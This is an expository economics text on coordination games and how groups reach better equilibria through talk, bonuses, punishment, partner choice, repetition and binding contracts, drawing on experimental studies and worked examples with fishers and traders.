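In the model, players from a large population meet in pairs, and now and then one of them reconsiders, usually choosing what is best against the current mix of choices but occasionally making a mistake. If the threshold is two thirds, a population that restrains tips into escalation once a third of its members have switched by mistake, but a population that escalates returns to restraint only once two thirds have. If mistakes are very rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time escalating. Once the threshold is below a half, which takes a β above 0.28, it spends almost all its time restraining. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that players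 who like risk enough end up at the equilibrium that is best for all, and players who dislike it enough end up at the safe one.

Laboratory evidence gives less support than one might expect to the idea that people avoid the better choice in coordination games because they are cautious about money. In some of their sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues paid students in chances to win a fixed prize of 35 dollars instead of in money. A student who wants the best chance of winning should then consider only how many chances a choice earns on average, however cautious they are about money. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from those of students paid in money in any of the sixteen games. People seem instead to avoid the better choice because they doubt that the other player will make it.

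Groups in this kind of model may also take a very long time to reach the long-run outcome. Crawford objects that such models let random mistakes continue forever, so the starting point stops mattering, whereas the students' uncertainty about each other faded within a few rounds and left each group at whatever effort level it had reached.

### Is failure the rule?

Devetag and Ortmann disagree with the many economists who took the Texas results to mean that coordination failure is common. They accept that the collapse of large groups in the original game is easy to reproduce, but argue that it depends on details that experimenters chose. Changing those details has usually helped. Groups did better when the best equilibrium paid more compared with the safe choice, or when they played more rounds for smaller stakes, so that players risked less money by trying a higher effort. Effort also tended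 to rise gradually when players could choose among 101 levels instead of seven, which made each step up small, though those players also had more rounds. In that experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin compared groups of five and seven, and found that first-round choices depended less on group size than on whether the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort affected payoffs.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from this, and from experiments in which players could talk, that failure is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups usually meet repeatedly and can speak to each other. Their evidence is better for the laboratory than for real groups. They admit that experimenters have hardly ever set payoffs and group sizes to match real cases, and a count of favourable designs doesn't show how many real groups are in favourable conditions. Two colleagues who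 share an office are much like the fixed pairs, but a thousand firms that each wait for the others to invest are more like a larger version of the group of fifteen students, without anyone to announce the lowest number.

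## Moving a group to a better equilibrium without a binding agreement

The students in Texas chose without talking to each other. If they had met beforehand and all promised to choose 7, nobody could have enforced the promise. But a student who believed the others would keep it would have had no reason to break it, because 7 is the best response to fourteen others who choose 7.

### Agreements that nobody has to enforce

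An agreement among many people may have to hold even if several of them change their actions together. Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium in 1959 as an outcome where no group of players can all gain by making such a change. Dubey's theorem covers these equilibria. Everyone choosing 7 in the minimum-effort game is a strong equilibrium, because no outcome pays anyone more than 1.30. Mutual restraint in the escalation game is also one. Many games have no strong equilibrium, including the shared-resource game, where the two fishers would both gain by cutting back together from 4 each to 3.

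Neither fisher would stick to that cut. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) therefore proposed a weaker test, in which a joint change counts against an agreement only if those making it would stick to it. A single player sticks to a change that is a best response. A group sticks to a change if no smaller group within it would gain from a further change that the smaller group would itself stick to. An equilibrium that passes this test is called coalition-proof. The fishers' equilibrium of 4 each is coalition-proof, although it isn't efficient.

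Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that when efforts are complements, the highest equilibrium is the only strongly coalition-proof one if each player's payoff rises with the others' efforts, and the lowest is the only one if each player's payoff falls with them.

For example, suppose the traders are all at their highest equilibrium, an effort of 3, and some of them agree to change their efforts while the rest stay put. They will keep the agreement only if each one's effort is a best response to everyone else's. If they agreed on more than 3, the traders outside the agreement would want to raise their effort too. Efforts would then climb until they reached an equilibrium above 3, but there isn't one. So they would keep a new agreement only if it involved less effort, and since each trader gains from the others' effort,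 that would leave them all worse off. If the traders are all at 1 instead, they can agree to go to 3 and will keep the agreement.

Milgrom and Roberts also prove that if efforts are complements and the game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof, however poor it is. Bowles and Chen's two workers, who share their output, therefore can't get from 0.28 each to 0.5 each just by talking.

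### Aumann's objection

The theorem shows which agreement the players would keep if they believed each other. Aumann argued in 1990 that they may have no reason to believe each other. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reproduces the game that Aumann used. Your own payoffs are:

| | The other plays safe | The other takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 7 | 8 |
| You take the risk | 0 | 9 |

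The better equilibrium is for both players to take the risk. But a player who intends to play safe gets 8 if the other takes the risk and only 7 otherwise, so that player will promise to take the risk to persuade the other to take it. Because players would make the same promise whether or not they meant it, Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

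The objection applies to the escalation game, where a state that plans to escalate gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival escalates, so it gains by promising restraint. The objection doesn't apply to the report game, because an author who plans to work one week gets 1 whatever the other author does, and so gains nothing by lying.

Joseph Farrell replied that the strength of Aumann's argument depends largely on when people decide. It is compelling if a player has already chosen the safe action before speaking. But a player who speaks first and decides afterwards does best to keep a promise to take the risk, if they expect others to believe it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. Economists call such talk "cheap talk" because it is free and binds nobody.

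### What happened when pairs could talk

The objection doesn't apply to an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992). The safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, and the risky choice paid 1,000 if both took it and 0 otherwise. In Charness's account, pairs never reached the better outcome in the last 11 of 22 rounds when neither player could send a message. They reached it 53 percent of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 90 percent when both could.

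Clark, Kay and Sefton then tested the objection in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), with 160 people in Manchester who each played ten rounds against ten different opponents. Some played the game that Cooper and colleagues had used. Others played a version in which the safe choice paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so a player who planned to play safe had a reason to lie about it. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both versions. In sessions where both players announced their intentions, most announced the risky choice in both versions. When both had announced it, players kept their word more than 96 percent of the time in the original game but less than half the time in the altered one.

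| Experiment | Does a safe player gain if the other takes the risk? | Confidence needed to take the risk | Better outcome without messages | Better outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 80% | 0% | 53% (one speaks), 90% (both speak) |
| Clark and colleagues, original game | No | 80% | 2% | 70% (both speak) |
| Clark and colleagues, altered game | Yes | 88% | 5.5% | 18.5% (both speak) |
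| Charness, game 1 | Yes | 67% | 21% | 84% (one speaks) |
| Charness, game 2 | Yes | 86% | 13% | 88% (one speaks) |
| Charness, game 3 | Yes | 88% | 17% | 86% (one speaks) |

In the altered game, messages slightly lowered the average payoff, from about 649 to 638, and raised the share of pairs in which only one player took the risk from 27 to 47 percent. In the original game, messages raised the average payoff from about 684 to 886.

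Charness found the opposite. He had students in Barcelona play three games like Aumann's, which differed in how much a player lost by taking the risk alone. In each pair, one student marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, and the other saw it before both chose. Senders announced the risky choice 95 percent of the time, and pairs reached the better outcome in 86 percent of cases. The risk in his third game was the same as in the altered game in Manchester.

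Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the message. Play became unpredictable and did not differ dramatically from play without messages, as Aumann's argument implies.

It isn't clear why messages worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Both players sent messages in Manchester and only one did in Barcelona, but Cooper and colleagues had found that messages worked better when both players sent them. The students in Barcelona might have felt bound by what they had marked on paper, but Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept only 12 percent of those promises. Aumann's objection is therefore wrong as a general prediction, since players often believe promises that might be lies, but the payoffs that worried him do seem to make talk less reliable.

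### Talk in larger groups

Blume and Ortmann (2007) had eight groups of nine play the minimum-effort game for eight rounds with the Texas payoffs. Before each round, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and everyone saw the distribution of announcements. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012), in *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, report that this made groups significantly more efficient than groups that couldn't communicate. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, point out that only one of the eight groups had everyone at 7 throughout. The announcements helped a good deal, but groups usually fell short of the best equilibrium.

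A single public recommendation can be as effective as nine announcements. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave every player a sheet recommending the highest effort. In groups whose members stayed together, this overcame the coordination failure if the experimenter also read the sheet aloud, so that each player knew that all the others had heard it. In groups whose members changed every round, the recommendation wasn't enough, and only a bonus for good coordination worked. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, groups of eight left written advice for the next eight players. The advice led their successors to the best outcome only if everyone received it and the experimenter read it aloud.

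### Growing a large group from a small one

Pairs usually reach the best equilibrium without talking, so a large group might reach it by starting as a pair and adding members. Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* with groups of twelve, using the Texas game with every payoff lowered by 0.40. Two students played the first several rounds while the other ten waited. The waiting students then joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time, and all twelve were playing by the last few of the 22 rounds.

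In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions, newcomers waited in another room and did not know what had happened in earlier rounds. Five more groups began with all twelve players.

| Group | Lowest effort in the fourth round with all twelve, by session |
|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
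| Grown, newcomers didn't know the history | 1, 1, 1 |

Effort did not stay high as groups grew if newcomers didn't know the group's history. In every session with uninformed newcomers, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, and the lowest effort was 1 by the time the group had eight members. Weber explains this with Crawford's learning model. A newcomer who knows that the lowest effort has always been 7 starts closer to 7, and the others can predict this. A newcomer who doesn't know the history has to guess, which makes everyone less sure what will happen.

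Slow growth with informed newcomers still failed about half the time. In one session, players came to expect the lowest effort to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own effort in advance. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the difference from the groups that began with twelve players is only marginally significant when each session counts as one observation.

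In a follow-up experiment, Weber let students act as managers and decide how fast their groups grew. All four managers added people too quickly, and the lowest effort dropped. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of twelve at effort levels 6 and 7. Managers may need to fail before they learn how slowly to grow a group.

### Bonuses

Growth does not help a group that is already large and stuck. Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied stuck groups using firms of four workers. The workers first played a minimum-effort game in which high effort brought little benefit, and most firms fell to low effort. The workers then received a larger bonus for coordinating on high effort, and effort rose. When the bonus later shrank, effort mostly stayed up. A temporary change should have this kind of lasting effect when efforts are complementary.

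More surprisingly, large bonuses worked no better than small ones. With the Texas payoffs and a choice between 1 and 7, a worker in a team of four should choose 7 only if at least 79 percent sure that each colleague will too. Doubling the return on the lowest effort lowers that threshold to 63 percent, and quadrupling it lowers it to 50 percent, so a larger bonus should persuade more people. Since it didn't, part of the bonuses' effect probably came from the change itself, which gave every worker a reason to expect the others to try again.

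Restarting the game without changing the payoffs does much less. Le Lec and colleagues had eight groups play eight rounds and then eight more under the same rules. Average effort rose briefly after the restart, then fell back to its earlier level of 2.1.

In a later experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that messages from a manager raised workers' effort more than bonuses did, especially when the workers could reply.

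### Competition between groups

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, set groups of seven against each other in the minimum-effort game. The group with the higher minimum got its normal payoffs and the other group got nothing. If they tied, everyone got half their normal payoffs. Matching the lowest effort in your own group is still a best response, so the same seven equilibria remain.

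| Version | Average effort in round 1 | Average effort in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| No competition, but groups see each other's minimum | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Winning group takes all | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Everyone keeps normal payoffs, winners get a bonus | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Part of the reason is that a player whose group has just lost earns zero, and so has nothing to lose by trying a higher effort. After a loss, the group's minimum effort rose 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent after a win.

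The players don't benefit on average from the winner-take-all version. If both groups reach the best equilibrium, they tie and each player gets half of 130 pesetas, or 65. If one group wins with everyone at 7, its members get 130 and the others get 0, which also averages 65. Players stuck at the worst equilibrium in the game without competition get 70. Winner-take-all competition helps whoever profits from the groups' effort, such as an employer. The bonus version helps the players, but only because someone outside the groups pays for it.

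### Punishment

Players can also discipline one another. Le Lec and colleagues had 24 more groups of eight play eight ordinary rounds, and average effort was about 2 by the end. For the next eight rounds, members of 12 groups could see everyone's effort and pay 10 cents to fine another member 20 cents. Members of the other 12 could only send disapproval points, which cost nobody anything.

Both changes immediately raised effort, to 4.5 with fines and 5.0 with disapproval. The effect of disapproval then wore off, and average effort in those groups was 2.6 in the last round, compared with 3.9 in the groups with fines. About a third of the groups with fines came close to the best outcome and another third improved considerably, while four stayed at the bottom. An earlier experiment by Dugar found that disapproval alone works in groups that can use it from the first round, so it may be better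 at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

Players didn't use the fines much. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fine has to be large enough to outweigh what a player gains by slacking. In the minimum-effort game, nobody gains by slacking while the others work, so a fine only has to convince the careful members that nobody will be careless, and the threat alone can do that.

### Choosing partners

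Players who can stop interacting with low-effort partners don't need to fine them. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let players in the minimum-effort game choose whom they interacted with. Groups reached the best equilibrium whatever their size, and payoffs were 40 to 60 percent higher than in groups without this choice. In the early rounds, players who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, and the excluded players then raised theirs. This remedy works only when group members can do without each other. People writing a report together can drop a slow colleague, but two states that share a border can't avoid each other.

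### Visible preparations and plans that can change

People can sometimes see what others are about to do. For example, a stag hunter carries different equipment from a hare hunter. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, builds a stag hunt on this idea. Each hunter prepares for stag or hare and gets an imperfect look at the other's equipment. Either can then call off the hunt, in which case both prepare again and lose some time.

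Suppose the payoffs are those of the escalation game, with 4 each for the stag and 2 each for hares. The other hunter usually brings hare nets but brings stag gear by mistake 5 percent of the time, and a look at the equipment is never wrong. If each delay costs 1 percent of the payoff, a hunter who always brings stag gear and waits for a match gets on average

(0.05 × 4) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4.

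A hunter who always brings nets gets 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05, so waiting is better and hunting hares together is no longer stable. If each delay reduces the payoff by 10 percent, waiting yields only 1.4 and the hunters stay with hares. Kuhle proves that as observations become accurate and the loss from delay becomes small, such small mistakes lead to the better outcome with probability close to one in every equilibrium.

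The proof depends on each hunter's right to call off the hunt. If one hunter can start it without the other's consent and at no cost, a hunter with stag gear may have to hunt alone, and all the equilibria of the ordinary game return. This seriously limits how far the proof applies to rival states, since neither can veto the other's attack.

Plans that are hard to change can help for a different reason. Suppose players post their planned efforts before a deadline, can revise them only at random moments, and must carry out whatever plan is posted at the end. A player who has posted a high effort is stuck with it for a while, so another player can safely follow. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested such a procedure in the minimum-effort game and found that it raised payoffs more than several forms of non-binding talk did.

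Spending money can be more convincing than a promise. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 606 students played in pairs for three rounds. In each round, a student could work alone for 73 points or choose a team task, which at first paid 87 if their partner also chose it and 17 if not. Before choosing, each could pay 15 points to raise the team payoff for the rest of the match. A student who planned to work alone would get nothing back from this investment, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply to it.

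Before anyone invested, a student needed to be 80 percent sure that their partner would choose the team task for it to be worth choosing, as in the game Cooper and colleagues used. Yet students chose the team task 86 percent of the time. This was partly because investments raised the payoff from teamwork. But Gill and colleagues find that one student's investment also made the other more likely to choose the team task in the same round, probably because it signalled what the investor would do.

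### Outcomes that are not equilibria

Coordinating on the team task had moved the same pairs of students to the better equilibrium, but they still invested less than would have been best for the pair, and only 43 percent of matches were fully efficient. Suppose an investment costs the investor 15 points and raises each partner's payoff by 10 points per round. With only one round left, the pair gains 5 points from the investment, but the investor loses 5.

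Language models show the same divide. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models in several games played in groups of ten. The models came close to the best outcome 64 percent of the time in a minimum-effort game, but only 0.5 percent of the time in a shared-resource game where taking as much as possible is always best for the individual.

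None of these remedies would hold Alfredo and Bob at 3 units of effort each in a single season. If Alfredo believes Bob's promise of 3, or sees him prepare for a short day, he has more reason to fish longer himself. Starting small doesn't help, because two fishers are already the smallest group and they end up at 4 each. A temporary bonus for restraint could bring them to 3, but once it ended, they would adjust to each other much as Cournot's two spring owners do, and by the fourth season they would be back within 0.1 of 4.

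## Agreements that the players must enforce themselves

Alfredo and Bob return to 4 units each if each responds only to what the other did last season. But they fish the same lake every year, so each can also make next season's effort depend on whether the other keeps a promise now. They could agree to put in 3 units each and to go back to 4 for good if either ever puts in more, a plan game theorists call a grim trigger. They don't need a court to enforce it, because 4 is each fisher's best response once the other has gone back to 4.

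### How much the future must count

Let δ be the weight a fisher gives to next season's payoff compared with this season's. It is below one if he is impatient or if there may be no next season. For example, a fisher who cares equally about all seasons but thinks there is a 70 percent chance of another has a δ of 0.7.

A fisher who keeps the agreement earns 18 every season. If he cheats, he does best with 4.5 units, which earns him 20.25 once and 16 in every later season. Cheating therefore gains 2.25 now and loses 2 in each later season. Those later losses are together worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so he keeps the agreement if

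2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.25, or δ ≥ 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

With three fishers, each earns 12 by keeping the agreement, 16 by cheating and 9 after it collapses. Cheating now gains 4 and loses 3 in each later season, so δ must be at least 4/7, or 0.57. For n fishers, the condition is

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n),

which is 0.61 for four fishers, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

If δ is too low to sustain 3 units each, the fishers can still sustain a less ambitious agreement. Holding effort at e units each, where e is between 3 and 4, requires δ ≥ 9(4 − e)/(20 − e). At 3.5 units each, they earn 17.5 each, which is three quarters of the possible gain, and need a δ of only 0.27. The required δ falls towards zero as e approaches 4, so even fishers who put little weight on the future can sustain some restraint. Close to the equilibrium, each fisher is already near his best response and gains almost nothing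 by cheating, but both still gain from each other's restraint.

### A known last season

Suppose the fishers know that the lake will close after twenty seasons. In the twentieth, they have no later seasons to protect, so each puts in 4 whatever happened before. Nothing they do in the nineteenth can then affect the twentieth, so each puts in 4 in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

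This works only because the one-season game has a single equilibrium. If it has several, the players can base their choices in the last round on what happened earlier. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, average payoffs in a long enough game with a known end can then come close to those of almost any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure against the worst the others can do. The players need only threats that they would be willing to carry out.

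The traders from earlier can enforce an agreement themselves if they trade for two rounds and can see each other's efforts. Their equilibria are at efforts of 1, 2 and 3, which pay each trader 0.5, 2 and 4.5. They would all do best if each put in 6.65, which pays each of them 10.56. They agree to put in 6.65 in the first round, then 3 in the second if everyone complied and 1 if anyone didn't. The best way to cheat in the first round is to put in 4.91, which pays 12.07. That gains the cheater 1.51 but loses them 4 in the second round, so nobody cheats. The second round needs no enforcement because both 3 and 1 are equilibria. With ten rounds, they can put in 6.65 in the first nine and 3 in the last.

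Traders can get stuck at the low equilibrium, but the threat of it also enforces their agreements, so removing it can make them worse off. If the rewards of trade rise from 6 to 6.2, the only equilibrium is an effort of 3.65. The traders then have nothing to threaten each other with, so they get 6.66 in each of the ten rounds. With the lower rewards and the threat, they averaged 9.95 a round.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found exactly when a threat of this kind is available. Only one player needs to have a better and a worse equilibrium in the one-shot game, provided the group can use the difference to steer that player in a way that gives a second player something to lose, and so on until every player has something to lose.

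When the game they repeat has a single equilibrium, players can also enforce an agreement with a threat from a later game. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat every repeated game as a finite one followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation depends on whether the end-game contains a severe enough threat. Suppose that after the last season Alfredo and Bob have to rebuild a jetty together, and that this job has one equilibrium worth 5 to each and another worth 1. Cheating in the last season gains 2.25, but the cheater loses 4 if the two then play the bad equilibrium at the jetty. So they can keep to 3 units until the lake closes.

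An endless game does not guarantee cooperation either. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 5. The game has no last round, but the weight players give the next round relative to the current one falls gradually towards one half. Cooperation needs a weight of at least 3/5, so it must fail eventually, and because both players foresee this, it fails from the start. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the required weight is one half. The weight never falls that low, so players who are patient enough at the beginning can cooperate throughout.

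### Too many agreements to choose from

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides the best one, which makes it hard to predict what players will do. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gave the standard version of this result for players who discount the future. On the lake, Bob can hold Alfredo to nothing by putting in 12 units, and Alfredo can do the same to Bob. So if both are patient enough, almost any division in which each earns something is an equilibrium of the repeated game. They can share the best total of 36 equally, split it 30 to 6, or both put in 5 units every season and earn 10 each, which is less than the 16 each would earn without an agreement.

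Even if the fishers consider only two plans, they face the selection problem again. Suppose δ is 0.75, and each fisher either follows the grim trigger or puts in 4 every season. The table gives Alfredo's total discounted payoff over all seasons, compared with getting 16 every season.

| | Bob follows the trigger | Bob always puts in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alfredo follows the trigger | 8 | −1 |
| Alfredo always puts in 4 | 4 | 0 |

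This is a stag hunt. Alfredo should follow the trigger if he thinks Bob is at least 20 percent likely to follow it. He needs to be 50 percent sure if δ is 0.6, and 80 percent sure if δ is 9/17. Repetition has turned a game with one bad equilibrium into one with a good and a bad equilibrium, and how easily the fishers reach the good one depends on how far δ exceeds the minimum.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this required confidence predicts what larger groups do. Students in Pittsburgh played 20 repeated games, each with a three-quarters chance of continuing after every round. Everyone got $20 in a round if all cooperated and $11 if nobody did. In some sessions, a player who defected while all the others cooperated got $9 more than the $20, and a player who cooperated when someone else didn't got $9 less than the $11. In other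 sessions, both differences were $1. The table shows behaviour in the last five games.

| Players | Gain from defecting | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperate in the first round | Cooperate in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

The minimum δ is one half in the first two rows and one tenth in the others, low enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium in every group. Yet in those last five games, the groups of four with the strong temptation and the groups of ten never got everybody to cooperate. Required confidence predicted behavior in later rounds well, except for the near-total collapse in the second row. It was less accurate for the first round, where people were more hopeful when the temptation was small.

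Groups that changed size halfway through adjusted to the new size. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 percent. When pairs became groups of four, it stayed high at first and then fell to 17 percent, so starting in pairs had no lasting benefit here.

Talk can help players choose an agreement that the prospect of future rounds enforces, but it can't replace that enforcement. The groups of four with the strong temptation cooperated far more when they could chat before each game, with 95 percent cooperating in the first round and 80 percent in later ones. In Charness's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people mostly broke their promises to cooperate. Chat also made no difference when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to one half, where cooperation is only barely an equilibrium.

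### Two producers and four

Economists call self-enforced restraint among producers tacit collusion, which comes at their buyers' expense. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran Cournot's game with two, three, four and five producers, and found some collusion between two producers and none among four or five. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, later experiments found the same pattern, including one in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Even in an experiment with 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four did so permanently.

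Adding producers raises both the minimum δ and the number of people whose behaviour each producer has to guess, so either could explain these results. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, separated the two by keeping the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and lone defection the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The minimum δ was therefore the same for every group size, and far below the actual δ. People could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. Cooperation still fell steadily, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine, and groups of four or more rarely had everyone cooperating at once. The difficulty of guessing what others will do is enough to break up a group, even when the threat of punishment gives its members as much reason to cooperate as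 it gives a pair.

Their experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people will settle on partial restraint. In some sessions, players had a slider that let them cooperate to any degree, so they could have started cautiously and built up trust. They cooperated much less than players with only two options. But the payoffs were close to linear, so small steps did not reduce the temptation to cheat as they do on the lake.

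### Complements, substitutes and the last few rounds

Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, asked which games make tacit cooperation easier. They had 110 students at Tilburg play one of four versions of a game in fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds, and everyone knew the number of rounds. In each round, both players chose a number from 0 to 28. In equilibrium, both would choose 14 and earn 27.71 points each. The best joint choice would earn them 41.94 each, but a player who cheated on it could earn 60.14. These payoffs and the steepness of the reaction curves were the same in all four versions. The versions differed only in whether a higher choice helped or hurt the other player, and whether the best response to it was to choose a higher or lower number.

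They scored each pair's average choice as 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at the best joint choice.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive spillovers | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Negative spillovers | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Whether spillovers were positive or negative made no significant difference to cooperation, which fits the earlier point that restraint is effort with its sign changed. Cooperation was more than twice as high when efforts were complements as when they were substitutes. Suppose spillovers are positive and one player raises effort from 14 to 25.5, the best joint choice. A partner who plays a best response goes up to 17.4 if efforts are complements, which the first player can see as a partial answer. If efforts are substitutes, the partner drops to 10.6, which looks like a betrayal.

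Of the 55 pairs, 22 reached the best joint choice and kept to it until the last few rounds, when cooperation collapsed, although the backward argument implies that everyone should have chosen 14 in every round. Eleven of these pairs had complements and took 7 rounds on average to reach that choice, while the eleven with substitutes took 14. A common explanation is that some people return cooperation for its own sake, so a selfish player who thinks the partner may be one of them does better by cooperating until the end is near.

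The advantage of complements is less clear when the game has no known end. *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021) reports that first-round choices were more cooperative with substitutes, where cooperating alone was less risky. The difference then faded because players with complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative move. *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* reports that, in repeated games with four actions per player, complements produced more collusion when players could revise their strategies along the way, and substitutes produced more when they couldn't. This fits the earlier result, since complements seem to help a pair recover from a poor start.

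### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

After someone cheats on the lake, the grim trigger leaves both fishers with a payoff of 16 each when they could have 18. With three fishers, all three fall from 12 to 9, including the two who kept their word. Everyone would gain by forgiving the cheat and cooperating again, but if they expect to do that, the threat won't deter cheating.

A group that can talk its way out of a bad equilibrium cannot use that equilibrium as a threat, which undoes the traders' two-round plan. Suppose one of them cheats in the first round. They are supposed to put in 1 in the second, but they all prefer 3, which is also an equilibrium, so a short conversation is enough to get them there. Since they will put in 3 in the second round whatever happens in the first, cheating goes unpunished, and they put in 3 in the first round as well.

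Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that as the game gets longer, the set of payoffs that players would not renegotiate shrinks either to a single point, as it does for the traders, or to a connected part of the Pareto frontier. Players can reach the frontier if they disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the hawk-dove version of the arms race, a state gets 5 for escalating alone, 0 for backing down and 4 if both show restraint. Two states could restrain themselves until the last round and then toss a coin to decide which one escalates, with a state that cheated earlier automatically losing the toss. Cheating would gain a state 1 but lose it 2.5 on average. The other state would have no reason to forgive the cheating, because it would now get 5 for certain in the last round.

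The fishers can use the same idea if they have no known last season. Suppose that after Alfredo cheats, he has to put in 2 units for one season while Bob puts in 4, and then both return to 3. Alfredo gets 12 in that season and Bob gets 24. Total effort is still 6, so no other outcome is better for both, and Bob won't agree to skip the punishment. If Alfredo refuses and puts in 4, he gets 16 but faces the same punishment the following season. Refusing gains him 4 now and loses him 6 a season later, so he accepts the punishment if δ is at least 2/3. A punishment that the fishers won't agree to skip therefore requires a higher δ than the grim trigger, which needs only 9/17.

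### Cheating that is hard to see

So far each fisher has known exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that Alfredo judges Bob's effort by his own catch, which also depends on the weather. If bad weather looks like cheating in one season out of twenty, a grim trigger ends an honest agreement after twenty seasons on average, and the minimum δ rises from 0.53 to 0.56. Missed cheating has a larger effect, raising the minimum δ to 9/13, or 0.69, if half of all cheating goes unnoticed. If the fishers are slower to punish, bad weather ends fewer honest agreements, but cheating becomes less risky.

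In theory, players can do better if their signals are related. A player who sees a bad signal can then estimate what the other player saw, and therefore whether the other is about to punish. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave people related signals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many took the relation into account, but they cooperated no more than people with unrelated signals, who were more forgiving.

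## Binding agreements on effort and what they require

If someone else enforces their agreement, Alfredo and Bob don't need patience or threats to keep it. Suppose each leaves a deposit of 3 with the harbour master, who keeps it if that fisher puts in more than 3 units. Cheating then earns 20.25 − 3 = 17.25, which is less than the 18 from keeping the agreement, so both keep it even if the lake is about to close for good. A deposit of 3 would also be enough to make them keep an agreement at any other point on the contract curve that both prefer to the equilibrium.

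Enforcement works in either kind of trap. It can hold the traders at an effort of 6.65, which isn't an equilibrium, and it can move students in the minimum-effort game from 1 to 7. But someone must be able to verify each player's effort well enough for a court or another enforcer to act on it, and everyone whose effort matters has to sign.

The penalty must also exceed the gain from cheating, and nobody can lose more than they own. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* reports that contractors on San Francisco's BART subway had to post performance bonds of 100 percent, but that bonds are impractical for poor workers. If the fishers on the lake can afford a deposit of only 1 each, that is still enough to hold them to 3⅓ units, where each earns 17.8 instead of 16.

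### Binding only if everyone signs

Suppose the fifteen students in the minimum-effort game can sign a binding promise to choose 7. If one student signs but another refuses and chooses 1, the student who signed still has to choose 7 and earns 0.10. Signing is as risky as choosing 7 was without a contract, so the students may all wait for one another to sign.

One extra clause removes the risk. The contract binds the signers only if all fifteen sign, and otherwise everyone is free to choose any effort. If a group without an agreement ends up at 1, a student's payoffs are:

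| | All the others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You sign | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| You refuse | 0.70 | 0.70 |

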